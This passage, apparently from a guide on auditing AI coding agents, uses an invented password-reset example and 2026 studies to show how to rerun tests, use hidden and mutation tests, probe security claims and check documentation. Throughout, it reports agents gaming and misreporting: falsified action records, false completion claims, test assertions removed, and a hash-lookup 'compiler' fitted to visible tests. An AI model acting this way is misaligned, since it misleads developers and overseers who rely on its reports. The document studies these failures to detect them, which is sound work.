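All these checks assume that the trajectory is genuine. Smyth and colleagues note that agents have falsified records of their own actions. A program outside the agent's reach therefore has to write the log.

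Gao and colleagues built StateSeal, a program that applies this separation to test results. It runs the tests on each proposed change outside the agent's process, and the agent can't get a change accepted by saying the work is finished. StateSeal runs the checks again on the final version before issuing a receipt, which contains a hash. It also links its log entries by hashes, so altering an entry would break its link to the next one.

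StateSeal correctly handled all 35 deliberately created failures in its own test set, including attempts to reuse evidence from the wrong version. This result shows that the program follows its rules, but Gao and colleagues don't present it as evidence that agents produce better repairs. StateSeal's checks are also reliable only if the computer it runs on and the tests it is given can be trusted.

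## Re-running tests and inspecting the end state

The trajectory does not support claim C, because the password-reset agent edited the token code after its last test run. An auditor can rerun the 48 tests on the delivered version. Claim D, that reset links expire after 30 minutes, also needs a live test.

### A clean run of the delivered commit

An agent's working folder may contain files it never committed, packages it installed by hand and a database it has already set up. Software that works there can fail everywhere else, so the auditor starts in an empty container, an isolated environment with its own files and packages:

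1. Check out the exact commit that the agent delivered.
2. Build it by following the project's written instructions, and note anything they leave out.
3. Run the test suite on the base commit in a second container, to learn which tests failed before the agent started.
4. Restore the original test files and test settings, and run the full suite on the delivered code.
5. Run the agent's own versions of the tests as a separate group.
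6. Run tests that the agent has never seen.
7. Query the server, database or outside service that the report mentions.

An agent's report can describe a version of the code that nobody received. Wang and colleagues had agents improve a program over several rounds, and the benchmark kept the version that scored best on the examples. In one run, GPT-5.5's final report described safer file writing that it had added in round four. The benchmark had kept the version from round three, in which the file GPT-5.5 later changed was still byte-for-byte identical to the original.

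Many delivered programs don't run. When Wang and colleagues executed the from-scratch builds on hidden cases, 157 of 270 executions (58.1%) produced nothing to grade, nearly all because the program exited with an error or ran out of time. In almost half of these failures, the program crashed within the first second. Some programs tried to install packages into their own folder, although the requirements prohibited this and the folder was read-only in the test environment.

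The refactoring tasks in *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), provide a model for the third and fourth steps. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. The benchmark runs a project's tests before and after the agent's change. The work fails if a relevant test goes from passing to failing or if the agent modified any test file.

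That last rule is too strict for most jobs, because developers usually want new tests. The auditor can instead restore the original tests. In Git, `git checkout <base> -- tests/` brings back every test file that the agent altered or deleted and leaves its new files in place. The auditor should restore the test settings too, since one line there can exclude a test. A restored test may fail for a good reason, such as the developer asking for different behaviour, so the auditor has to compare each failure with the request.

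*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* looked for tampering in 504 steps by four coding agents. The agents edited test files in 445 of them, as the tasks required. In 45 steps, they removed assertions (the lines that compare a result with the expected one) from existing test files, 101 lines in total. But they never marked a test to be skipped, and the agent's tests never passed in a step where the original ones failed. Restoring the original tests would have exposed nothing in that study, but the repositories were tiny and the precaution takes only one command.

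In the invented example, all 48 tests pass on the delivered commit, and so do the original tests. The auditor records this result beside claim C but still rates the agent's report as unsupported.

### Mocks

One of the 48 tests requests a reset link and checks that the application sends an email, but it uses a mock mail sender, a stand-in that accepts every message. The test would pass even if the application had the wrong address for the real mail server. The agent also changed the mail module to ignore delivery errors and didn't report the change. The test can't detect this because the mock never produces a delivery error.

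Mocks make tests fast and stop them from emailing customers, so the auditor keeps the mocked tests and adds a run with something closer to the real component, such as a local mail server that rejects some messages. The OpenCode plugin that started only with a mock client would have failed such a run immediately.

### Tests that the agent has not seen

An agent that can run a test suite can also fit its code to that suite. In the from-scratch builds by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.6 wrote a 2,073-line database-analysis program that recognised the two example requests by their wording and ran queries written for each. Its score on the examples rose from 38 to 99 over ten rounds and ended at 96. On five of the six hidden requests, the program stopped after a hundredth of a second with the message "Unknown case type: None". It failed on the sixth because it looked for a table that didn't exist.

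Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this problem on 30 larger tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. Each task has a written specification and two test suites. The agent can run the visible suite as often as it likes, and each of those tests covers one feature. The held-out tests combine the same features without adding requirements. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a held-out test may use all three in one query. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

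$$\Delta = s_{\text{val}} - s_{\text{test}}$$

Here $s_{\text{val}}$ is the share of visible tests that pass and $s_{\text{test}}$ the share of held-out tests.

In the most extreme case, Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" computed a hash of the input program, looked up the stored output and produced code that printed it. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program that managed the run discarded the real compiler because the lookup table scored higher on the visible tests.

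Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, the agent wrote each feature separately and the features failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues call $\Delta$ the "reward hacking gap", but a positive gap doesn't show that an agent gamed the tests. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so an agent that tried its best would also show a gap. In either case, the agent could truthfully report "all tests pass" about software that doesn't work, so the auditor faces the same problem.

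The gap also tends to grow with the size of the job. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but all had one. The main agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code with Opus 4.6, so newer models may do better.

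Showing the agent more tests does not reliably solve the problem. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible suite, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler rose by 25 points. Wang and colleagues told the agent to write and run additional test cases of its own. The average score on a document-translation task rose from 39.2 to 48.9, which is within the normal variation between runs, and the score on a slide-making task barely changed.

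A test suite can also omit a whole class of behaviour. Zhao and colleagues tested a separate C compiler of 186,000 lines, which Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed all 900-plus programs in GCC's "torture" suite and 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests, but only 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs. For example, the compiler accepted a call with three arguments to a function that takes two, where GCC reports an error. The torture suite had checked only that valid programs work. Tests of a reset link can have the same gap if they all use fresh links. Security patches can similarly pass weak tests.

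Claims about speed also need to be tested under held-out conditions. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues append to their paper, agents tried to speed up small GPU routines. In 73.8% of the optimisations, the routine ran faster by itself, but the full model's training run either got no faster or failed.

To apply this to a single pull request, the auditor writes a few tests based on the original request before reading the agent's code. The tests should combine features and include inputs the software must reject, and the agent must not have access to them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* stored its hidden tests where the agent's user account could not read them, then searched the transcripts and diffs for their file paths. The search flagged six of 807 step records, but none was an actual read of the tests. Once an agent has seen a hidden test's failure messages, it can fit its code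 to that test too, so a second round of repairs needs some new tests.

### Breaking the code on purpose

Agents write many of the tests that later support their claims. Mutation testing checks whether such a test can detect a fault. An auditor deliberately breaks working code and reruns the test. If the test still passes, a pass is not evidence that this part of the code works.

The test-writing tasks in *SWE Atlas* use this method. An agent receives a description of some behaviour in a real project and has to write tests for it, along with a manifest, which is a list of every test it added. Raghavendra and colleagues apply two checks that suit any report containing the words "I added tests":

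- A language model compares the manifest with the agent's changes and decides whether the list is true.
- A program runs the listed tests twice, first on the working code and then after replacing the relevant code with a stub that does nothing. The tests must pass the first time and fail the second.

Most models did well on the manifest. The mutation check separated them more, because agents often wrote thorough-looking tests with weak assertions. In one task, the code under test processed incoming mail in paperless-ngx, a document archive. GPT-5.4 tested it with messages that the program had already seen, and asserted that the function returned 0, that the number of calls was 0 and that the mailbox still held two messages. These assertions also hold if the function does nothing, so the test passed on the stub. The reference solution used unread messages and checked that the function marked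 them as read, which the stub can't do.

An agent completes one of these tasks only if its tests pass both checks and cover every case that human experts listed as essential. The best system, GPT-5.4 in Codex, did this in 44% of attempts. Better models wrote fewer tests, so an auditor shouldn't treat a long list of new tests as a sign of quality.

Replacing a whole function with a stub is a crude form of mutation. A test may fail when the function is gone but still pass when the function contains a small mistake. Conventional mutation tools make many small changes, such as turning "less than" into "greater than", and report how many cause a test to fail. For the password-reset feature, an auditor could change the limit from 30 minutes to 300 and see whether any of the 48 tests fails.

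The agent's expiry test moves the clock forward, opens the link and checks that the server refuses it. With a longer limit on the link's lifetime, the link still opens and the test fails, as it should. It is a sound test of the code that the agent wrote. But mutation can only break code that exists, so it can't reveal a check that the agent forgot to write.

*SWE Atlas* also shows that a passing test suite can miss important problems. On its refactoring tasks, every model would have had a pass rate of 60% to 80% if only the tests counted. The rates were roughly 15 to 40 points lower on the experts' essential criteria, often because the agent had left the old code beside the new. Maintainers also reject code that passes its tests, for this and other reasons.

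### Claim D after 31 minutes

A password reset takes two requests to the server. The user opens the emailed link, and the server shows a page that asks for a new password. When the user submits the page, the browser sends the new password and the link's token to the submission endpoint. A link has expired only if the server refuses the token on both requests.

The auditor creates two links for a test account and tests one with the clock moved to 29 minutes after creation and the other at 31 minutes. The web server and database clocks have to move together, because if they differ, a link may appear to expire early or not at all. The test submits the new password directly to the endpoint, whether or not the page opened, and then tries to log in with it.

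| Age of the link | Opening the link | Submitting a new password | Logging in with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 minutes | Page appears | Accepted | Works |
| 31 minutes | Refused | Accepted | Works |

The first row shows that the test works. Without it, a refusal at 31 minutes could come from a mistake in the auditor's script. The second row contradicts claim D. The agent put the expiry check on the page but not on the submission endpoint, so an expired token still changes the password.

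Most users would never notice, because their browser shows that the link has expired, and the agent's own test confirms it. But somebody who finds an old reset email can skip the page and send the token to the endpoint. A user who opens the page after 29 minutes and takes five minutes to choose a password will also be able to reset it. The agent could truthfully have written that the link page won't open after 30 minutes.

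The last column protects against a different mistake, which is trusting the server's response. A server can return a success message without saving anything, or an error after making the change, so the auditor logs in to see what happened to the account.

### Querying the system that holds the result

Ten of the tasks by Wang and colleagues asked builders to add features to existing agents, such as the coding agent OpenHands. The finished products reported on their own work, and the benchmark compared their reports with their logs, files and state. In 13 of the 33 deliveries, at least one report was false. One product reported that it had applied a change to a workspace exactly once, but an independent record showed that it had applied nothing, and a file was missing from the workspace. The operation was marked complete in the product's own log, so an auditor who read only that log would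 have believed the report.

It also helps to check what should have stayed the same. In another OpenHands delivery, the software had to cancel a job and ignore any messages that arrived late. It set the job's status to "cancelled", as required, but it also accepted all 80 late messages, and its revision counter rose from 5 to 85. For the password-reset feature, an auditor would check that a refused request leaves every account's password unchanged.

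The auditor needs a read-only account for these queries and should run destructive tests on a copy of the system. The auditor should also confirm which commit the server is running. Otherwise, the auditor can make the same mistake as the agent that reported a deployment as healthy while the old process was still running.

### Completion claims compared with outcomes

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared what agents claimed with what the database contained. The first dataset came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the required state. Of 9,876 runs with eight model families, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the closing messages of the failed runs by phrases such as "has been processed" or "I'm unable to". A manual check of 200 messages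 agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time.

The agent claimed success in 616 of the failed runs (36%). The share was 45% for the airline and 47% for the shop, but only 3% for the telecom company, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when somebody else can see the outcome, but the telecom tasks differed in other ways too, and Advani warns against treating the difference as causal.

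These figures are shares of failed runs. False success occurred in about 6% of all runs. If every successful run also ended with a claim of completion, about 7% of those claims were false.

The second set came from AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated shopping, music and payment apps. The agent records "success" or "fail" in a database when it finishes, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Agents recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. This percentage is a poor estimate for current coding agents because the models were old, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and Advani left out two agent designs that always record success.

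In AppWorld, runs that falsely reported success typically contained many calls that read data and few that changed any. If an agent reports that it has updated a record, the auditor can check the trajectory for a call that could have updated it. If there is none, the claim is almost certainly false.

Reading the transcript is a weaker check than querying the database, which can directly establish whether the agent completed the task. Advani gave tau2-bench transcripts to five language models and asked whether the agent had completed the task. He scored them by how often they rated a false success as more suspicious than a genuine one, where guessing gives 0.5. The best result was 0.64, and giving the models the full task specification didn't improve it. The models tended to rate a run as successful when its closing message was confident. A simple statistical classifier trained on earlier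 runs reached about 0.83, but when it flagged a tenth of the runs for review, half of the flags were false alarms.

Wang and colleagues compared final reports with the agent's own records instead of the outcome. They examined 61 reports, 42 on building an agent from scratch and 19 on improving an existing one. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine said the work was complete. One improvement report stated that two tasks had scored zero in every round, but the agent's notes recorded scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. The report also omitted four tasks that had got worse.

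More than one in five of the 40 reports that claimed completion conflicted with the records, while none of the 21 that admitted partial work or failure did. An auditor with little time should therefore start with the reports that claim completion.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* checked agents' reports against hidden tests. Its single author built 20 small web applications, each with a three-step task, and wrote the tests from the task descriptions before any agent ran. Four agents worked on the tasks with no rules file, a 278-word file of coding rules, or a neutral file of similar length. The study counted an overclaim when the agent's message claimed completion but fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. The author confirmed 13 overclaims, two of them in a separate set of tasks involving a planted software package.

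| | Advani | Wang and colleagues | *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work** | Customer service and personal apps | Building and improving agents | Small web applications |
| **Standard** | State of the database | The agent's own records | Hidden tests |
| **What counts as false** | A claim of success after a failed run | A report that the records contradict | A claim of completion with fewer than half of the hidden tests passing |
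| **Result** | 616 of 1,730 failed runs; 1,425 of 1,879 in AppWorld | 9 of 61 reports | 13 reports, including 11 of 209 completion claims in the main tasks |

The 11 overclaims in the main tasks all came from Codex working under the rules file. Under one rule, Codex had to make certain requests safe to repeat by requiring a special key from the sender. It applied this rule to parts of the application that the task had not mentioned. The hidden tests never sent the key, so the software rejected their requests. Codex passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without a rules file and 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

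These cases are much less damning than the word "overclaim" suggests. Codex's own tests had passed, as it reported, and in all four affected repositories it stated in its first message that the new key was required. The 11 reports came from only four separate mistakes, because later steps inherited the problem from the first. The rules file required agents to choose the strictest reading of an unclear requirement, and the author accepts that Codex's reading was defensible. Another rule required them to implement exactly what the task specified, and the author wrote the hidden tests to fit that rule.

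A hidden test reflects its author's reading of the request, so when one fails, the auditor should check that the request requires the tested behaviour before recording the agent's claim as contradicted. For Claim D, the request clearly does, because the developer asked for links that stop working after 30 minutes.

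## Checking security claims

Claim E of the password-reset report is that the endpoint is rate-limited. An auditor can test this because it describes something the server should do. If the agent had written only that the feature is "secure", the auditor would first have to replace that word with properties: who may call what, with which input, how often, and what must never happen. For the password-reset feature, they might look like this:

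| Question | Property | Request that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Who may do what? | A link can change the password of only one account | Send one account's token with another account's name |
| With which input? | The server accepts only unused tokens that it issued | Send a token twice, then send one with a changed character |
| How often? | Nobody can request links without limit | Ask for 20 links within a minute |
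| What must never happen? | A reply reveals whether somebody has an account | Compare the replies for a registered and an unregistered address |

### Vulnerabilities in agent-written code

Agents often leave out security protections when nobody asks for them. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) made 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities by removing the code around each one at three sizes, from a single function to a large part of the project. Six agents wrote the missing code from specifications that never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and attacked the running program. The agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that both worked and withstood the attacks, at only 25.1%.

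Success rates varied widely by type of weakness. Across all six agents, 34.3% of attempts succeeded on memory-safety tasks, where the defence is often a local check that careful programmers include anyway. Only 0.7% succeeded on tasks where the program had to withhold information. The code alone doesn't show who should see which data, so somebody has to state it. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, but tasks that required withholding information still had some of the lowest scores for every model they retested. The word "secure" seems too vague as an instruction, and it is about as vague in an agent's report of its own work.

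The agents' own tests didn't solve the problem either. Kimi-K3 rebuilt a service that imports uploaded archives and wrote 33 checks for it. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because the agent had chosen a file parser that lets an uploaded file create arbitrary objects inside the program.

The 25.1% comes from tasks that each cover a place where a real project had a vulnerability, and the selection favoured difficult cases, so it is not an estimate for ordinary code. Alibaba's Qwen team took part in the study, and its model Qwen3.8-Max drafted the specifications and helped write the tests. Qwen3.8-Max ranked in the middle of the models tested, so there is no obvious sign that it benefited.

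Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, sampled 200 public web applications that were already in use and that Claude Code or Lovable, an app-building service, had written almost entirely. AI auditors searched for vulnerabilities, and two people with security expertise had to agree on each one. The reviewers confirmed at least one vulnerability in 91% of the applications. Of all the applications sampled, 64% failed to control who could reach some data or function.

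Neither study shows that agents write less secure code than people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests by agents and humans and found no class of vulnerability that was significantly more common in those by agents. Passwords and keys written into the code appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests, compared with 2.2% of humans'.

These rates also measure how often code is vulnerable, not how often security claims are false. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026) leaves to future work the question of how often security statements in AI-written pull requests are wrong.

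### What scanners find and miss

A static analyser reads code without running it and looks for patterns that its rules define as dangerous, such as a database command that includes a user's raw input. *SPLASH* (2026) points out that a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. The password-reset feature has this kind of flaw, because the submission endpoint never checks a token's age. The code there looks normal, and a general-purpose scanner's rules don't include the developer's requirement that links expire.

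In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) looked for exploitable weaknesses in code that security scanners had passed. They ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files from three security datasets, and neither scanner reported anything in 654 of them. A language model then searched those 654 files for weaknesses, and a second agent tried to exploit the suspected weaknesses in an isolated container. The second agent confirmed exploitable weaknesses in 83 files (12.7%). Six of the confirmed weaknesses were missing authorization checks, and another six were missing limits on resource use, a category that includes missing rate limits. Neither scanner had reported a weakness of either type in any of the 1,355 files.

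The 12.7% comes mostly from one dataset of deliberately risky code, which supplied 88% of the confirmed weaknesses. The same small model both proposed and confirmed the weaknesses, so it may have repeated its own mistakes. But the second agent tested only what the first had suspected, so the remaining files may contain more weaknesses.

Scanners did no better in other comparisons. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), people judged 61% of the generated code samples secure, and the scanner CodeQL agreed with them on 61% of samples. A tool that approved every sample would also have agreed on 61%. Semgrep agreed on 65%. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested pattern-based scanners on 90 flaws that a mathematical solver had proved to exist in generated code. The scanners caught two, and CodeQL caught none.

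Dependency scanners such as `npm audit` compare a project's packages with a database of known vulnerabilities, so they can't recognise a flaw that nobody has reported. Agents also sometimes suggest packages that don't exist, and OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that attackers register malicious packages under those invented names. A new malicious package may not be in the database, so the auditor should also check each new package's age, maintainers and download count. The password-reset diff doesn't change the list of packages, so only the existing ones need a scan.

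Secret scanners look for text that resembles a password or access key. In one application that Deng and colleagues audited, the project's instructions told the agent to "protect" an OpenAI key with a variant of the Caesar cipher, which moves each letter one or two places along the alphabet depending on its position in the key. The agent put the shifted key in the code. A scanner that searches for the usual prefix, "sk-", would miss it because the shifted key begins with "ul-", but anyone who found the key could easily shift it back.

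### Requests that the server must refuse

A negative test sends a request that should fail. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, had the two agents build the same web application in 12 sessions, then ran 33 scripted tests on each result. One test requested a user's jobs without logging in, which should return error 401. Another opened an administrator's page as an ordinary user, which should return error 403.

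Bandit, Semgrep and two dependency scanners found no problems in any of the 12 applications, but the scripted tests found many. For example, in two of three sessions with the web framework Next.js, Claude Code's application accepted a file ending in .exe, although the prompt allowed only CSV and JSON files. None of the 12 applications slowed down or blocked a script that sent 20 failed logins in quick succession. The prompts hadn't asked for a login limit, so its absence doesn't make any report false, but it shows that a clean scan is no evidence for a claim like E.

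OWASP recommends adding negative tests that the agent did not write, with inputs such as expired tokens and malformed data. It also recommends that people write the tests for logins and permissions, because an agent that misinterprets a rule may make the same mistake in both the code and its tests.

A server that refuses every request will pass any test that only checks whether forbidden requests are refused, so the auditor should pair each forbidden request with a similar one that has to succeed. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a repair in which an agent added a filter that blocked dangerous keywords in database queries but also rejected harmless queries containing a name such as "attach".

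### Tracing a protection to its route

A route links an address to the code that handles requests to it. Many protections are middleware, which is code that runs before the request is handled and can reject it. Middleware has no effect until a developer connects it to a route, so finding it in the diff doesn't show that it protects anything.

DryRun Security, a company that sells code scanning, had Claude Code, Codex and Gemini build two applications. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, DryRun found at least one security issue in 26 of 30 pull requests. The company counted the issues with its own scanner and has a commercial interest in a high number, so the figure needs independent confirmation. It also found that every codebase defined rate-limiting middleware, but no agent connected it to the application.

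Wu and colleagues' security experts found the same kind of mistake in work by GLM-5.3, which delivered checks that were "declared but never called". In an application from Deng and colleagues' sample, an agent also added middleware that required an access key and connected it to a new group of routes, but left 11 older handlers unprotected. A search for the middleware's name would have found it in use, so the auditor has to list all the routes and check which protections each one passes through. The list should include other kinds of connection, because agents in DryRun's test correctly checked logins for ordinary requests but not for WebSockets, the long-lived connections that the game used.

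In the invented example, the diff appears to support claim E. The new module for reset links contains a function called `limitRequests`, which counts each sender's requests and refuses the sixth within an hour. But a search of the repository finds that name only where the agent defined the function. The route for the reset form goes straight to the code that sends the email:

```
// The agent's version
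app.post("/password-reset", sendResetLink)

// The same route with the limit connected
app.post("/password-reset", limitRequests, sendResetLink)
```

A test that calls `limitRequests` directly would pass with either version.

The claim could still be true if something outside the application limits requests, such as a proxy server that receives them first. So the auditor starts a copy of the complete system, including any proxy, and sends 20 requests from one address within a minute. The server accepts all 20, and 20 emails arrive at the local mail server, which contradicts claim E.

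To check that the script can detect a limit, the auditor connects the function in a separate copy, a one-word repair, and repeats the burst. The server then accepts five requests and refuses the sixth. The auditor should also request links for one account from several addresses, in case the function counts each address separately.

### Fixes that stop the crash

When an agent claims to have fixed a vulnerability, an auditor can repeat the attack, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the fix is right. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) studied this with 112 historical bugs from 84 open-source projects. Each bug came with an input or small program that triggered it, the project's existing tests, and the tests that the maintainers had added with the real fix. The agents did not see the maintainers' new tests.

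| Model | Patches that stop the crash | Patches that pass the existing tests | Patches that pass the maintainers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash, 32.7% failed the maintainers' tests. Nearly every patch passed the existing tests, so those tests caught few of the failures.

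A bug in the programming language PHP shows how two plausible fixes can differ. PHP's `range()` function, which lists the values between two limits, crashed when one limit was a number and the other an empty list. The maintainers corrected the check that decides how to treat mixed types. A more defensive patch could instead raise an error whenever either limit isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but the defensive one breaks valid calls such as `range(9.9, '0')`, which mixes a number with text.

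Le and colleagues call a fix that stops the attack but breaks part of the feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance and hides the underlying vulnerability. This is too strong for cases like `range()`, where the defensive patch does remove the vulnerability. Even an incomplete repair has some value if it blocks a known attack. But the argument holds for a patch that blocks one input and leaves the flaw exploitable through others. If the agent reports that flaw as fixed, people have a reason to close the ticket and remove any temporary protection, whereas they would keep investigating a vulnerability they knew was open.

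A patch can fail the maintainers' tests because it fixed only part of the flaw, it broke something nearby, or the tests were too narrow, so the 32.7% isn't the share of patches that leave software open to attack. The bugs also come from well-maintained projects, and each result comes from a single run. Newer models may do better. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, reports success rates of 81% to 84% for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on another set of real vulnerabilities, but the bugs and tests differ, which makes the numbers hard to compare.

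A patch can also fail by leaving the vulnerability in place while the software keeps working. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) scored 319 generated patches for Java vulnerabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. They averaged 0.83 for preserving functionality and 0.25 for fixing the security problem. To check a claimed fix, an auditor needs to try the original attack, variations on it, and legitimate requests that resemble it.

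### Wording a security verdict

Pourleyli and colleagues describe a clean scan as evidence of reduced risk, not of security. When their agent's attacks failed, they recorded the weakness as "not triggered" and warned that it might still be exploitable under other conditions. They used "inconclusive" only for weaknesses they couldn't test reliably. An auditor can do the same by stating the property checked, the version of the code, the attempts made and the result.

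*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) argues that a reviewer who blocks a pull request for security reasons should identify the vulnerability and support the diagnosis with evidence from the repository. If the reviewer rejects a dangerous change for the wrong reason, the developer will fix the wrong thing.

For the password-reset feature, the wording might be:

| Evidence | Overstated verdict | Accurate verdict |
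|---|---|---|
| Semgrep finds nothing | "The feature has no vulnerabilities." | "Semgrep's default rules found nothing in the delivered commit. This scan did not test link expiry, request limits or access to other accounts." |
| The server accepts 20 requests within a minute | "The feature is insecure." | "Claim E is contradicted. The server accepted 20 requests from one address because no route uses `limitRequests`." |
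| The server refuses a used link and a link for another account | "Nobody can take over an account." | "The server refused both attempts. A security reviewer has not yet read the code." |

The security row of the audit table stays at "not checked" until the reviewer has both tried to misuse the software and read its code. If an agent reports "security scan passed", the auditor can mark that claim as supported after finding the passing scan in the trajectory, but the verdict covers only the scan.

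## Checking documentation and accessibility claims

The diff contradicts claim B because the agent never changed the README. Even if it had, the auditor would still need to check whether a reader could set up password reset by following the new text. Claim F, that the reset form is accessible, raises a similar problem. A program can confirm that the email field has a label, but a person has to judge whether the label explains what to type.

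### Four checks on documentation

In *DOGBENCH*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents update a product's user documentation. They audited 1,267 documentation patches by agents, and the faults they found suggest four checks.

The simplest check is whether the text is where its reader would look. A program can search for a heading and test the links. However, 20.7% of the patches had text that readers were unlikely to find, such as a new page that the relevant guide didn't link to.

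The auditor then compares the text with the code. Searching the code for every name in the documentation will catch invented commands and settings, but only 6.1% of the patches contained these, while 36.6% misdescribed something real. One agent wrote that Helm 4, a tool for installing software on clusters of servers, uses a method called Server-Side Apply by default when installing or upgrading. This is true of new installations, but software first installed with Helm 3 keeps the older method after an upgrade. The agent explained this correctly later in the same patch, but only after stating the wrong rule. A search would not have caught the error because every name in the faulty sentence is real.

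The third check is to run the examples in a fresh container, in the order a reader would. In one human-written procedure for OpenCost, a tool for tracking cloud costs, the first command stores a credential in one namespace (a separate compartment of the cluster) and a later command updates the application in another. Neither command is wrong by itself, but the procedure fails because the application can't read a credential from another namespace.

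Finally, the auditor lists what changed for users and looks for each item in the documentation. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex, had to document a new data type in Jujutsu, a version-control program. Three functions now returned this type, but the agent corrected the entries for only two of them. In 30.1% of the audited patches, the agent had stopped searching once it found one plausible page to edit, and missed other pages that the change affected.

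### Grading documentation by what its readers need

The benchmark has 292 tasks from open-source projects. The agent receives a project as it was before a change, along with either the new code or a report that something is undocumented. The documentation needs an update in 205 tasks. In the other 87, the agent should leave it alone, because unnecessary text makes the useful parts harder to find. The agents had no internet access. In an earlier version of the benchmark, agents looked up the original pull request in 31% of runs.

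Before choosing a grading method, Liu and colleagues tried two others. They generated questions from the original pull request and checked whether a model could answer them from the agent's documentation. The questions were often too broad, or about technical details that had little to do with readers' goals. They also turned documentation into executable tests. This worked well for step-by-step procedures, but when a test failed, it was hard to tell whether the cause was the agent's text, older text around it, the environment or a wrong assumption in the test. An auditor checking a single pull request can still use such tests, because they have time to trace each failure by hand.

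They settled on a rubric for each task, a list of narrow pass-or-fail criteria. There are about 16 per documentation task. For a Helm change that allows several documents in one settings file, separate criteria can ask whether the text says that Helm processes them in order, that later values take precedence and that nested settings merge. The score of a patch is

$$q = 100 \cdot \frac{\max(0,\ p - g)}{n}$$

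where $n$ is the number of criteria that apply, $p$ is the number that the patch passes, and $g$ is the number of prohibited items it contains, such as an invented command. Some criteria are blocking, which means that failing one is enough to require a revision. A patch that fails a blocking criterion can't score more than 60, however well it does on the rest. The Jujutsu patch scored 44.4.

Models wrote the rubrics and judged the patches. On a sample of 330 criteria, the judging model's verdicts matched a human reference 93.9% of the time, although the humans did not work blind.

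The combined score is the harmonic mean of average patch quality, $D$, and the share of no-update tasks that the agent correctly left alone, $N$:

$$C = \frac{2DN}{D + N}$$

The table shows the results on 117 tasks that the researchers keep private. The last column covers the 82 tasks that needed an update.

| Agent | Patch quality (D) | Correctly left alone (N) | Combined score (C) | Updates without a blocking defect |
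|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max in OpenCode | 34.1 | 77.1% | 47.3 | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 44.1 | 48.6% | 46.2 | 39.0% |
| GLM 5.2 in OpenCode | 30.1 | 82.9% | 44.2 | 23.2% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code in OpenCode | 34.6 | 60.0% | 43.9 | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 27.1 | 85.7% | 41.2 | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 30.8 | 57.1% | 40.0 | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 42.0 | 28.6% | 34.0 | 36.6% |

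The last column matters most to an auditor. Even GPT-5.6 Sol delivered no patch or one with a blocking defect in 61% of the tasks that needed an update. GPT-5.5 came last overall because it also edited the documentation in 25 of the 35 tasks where it should have left it alone.

These scores are not percentages of expert performance. Some human patches that maintainers had merged also failed blocking criteria, and one scored 31.2. The rubrics may also be stricter than a typical reviewer, since only 59.8% of the generated criteria in a sample matched criteria that maintainers had approved. Each agent attempted each task once. Two of the researchers work for Promptless, which builds documentation agents.

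The most common fault, found in 45.5% of the audited patches, was missing information that readers needed to finish their task. An accurate patch can also leave out the reason for a feature. For example, GPT-5.5 correctly documented how to select an older version of Apollo Federation in a programming library, but didn't explain that the reason to do so is to stay compatible with an older router. In one task from *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026), a coding agent did no better with a generated description of the code's behavior than with no documentation.

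### What an accessibility scan can decide

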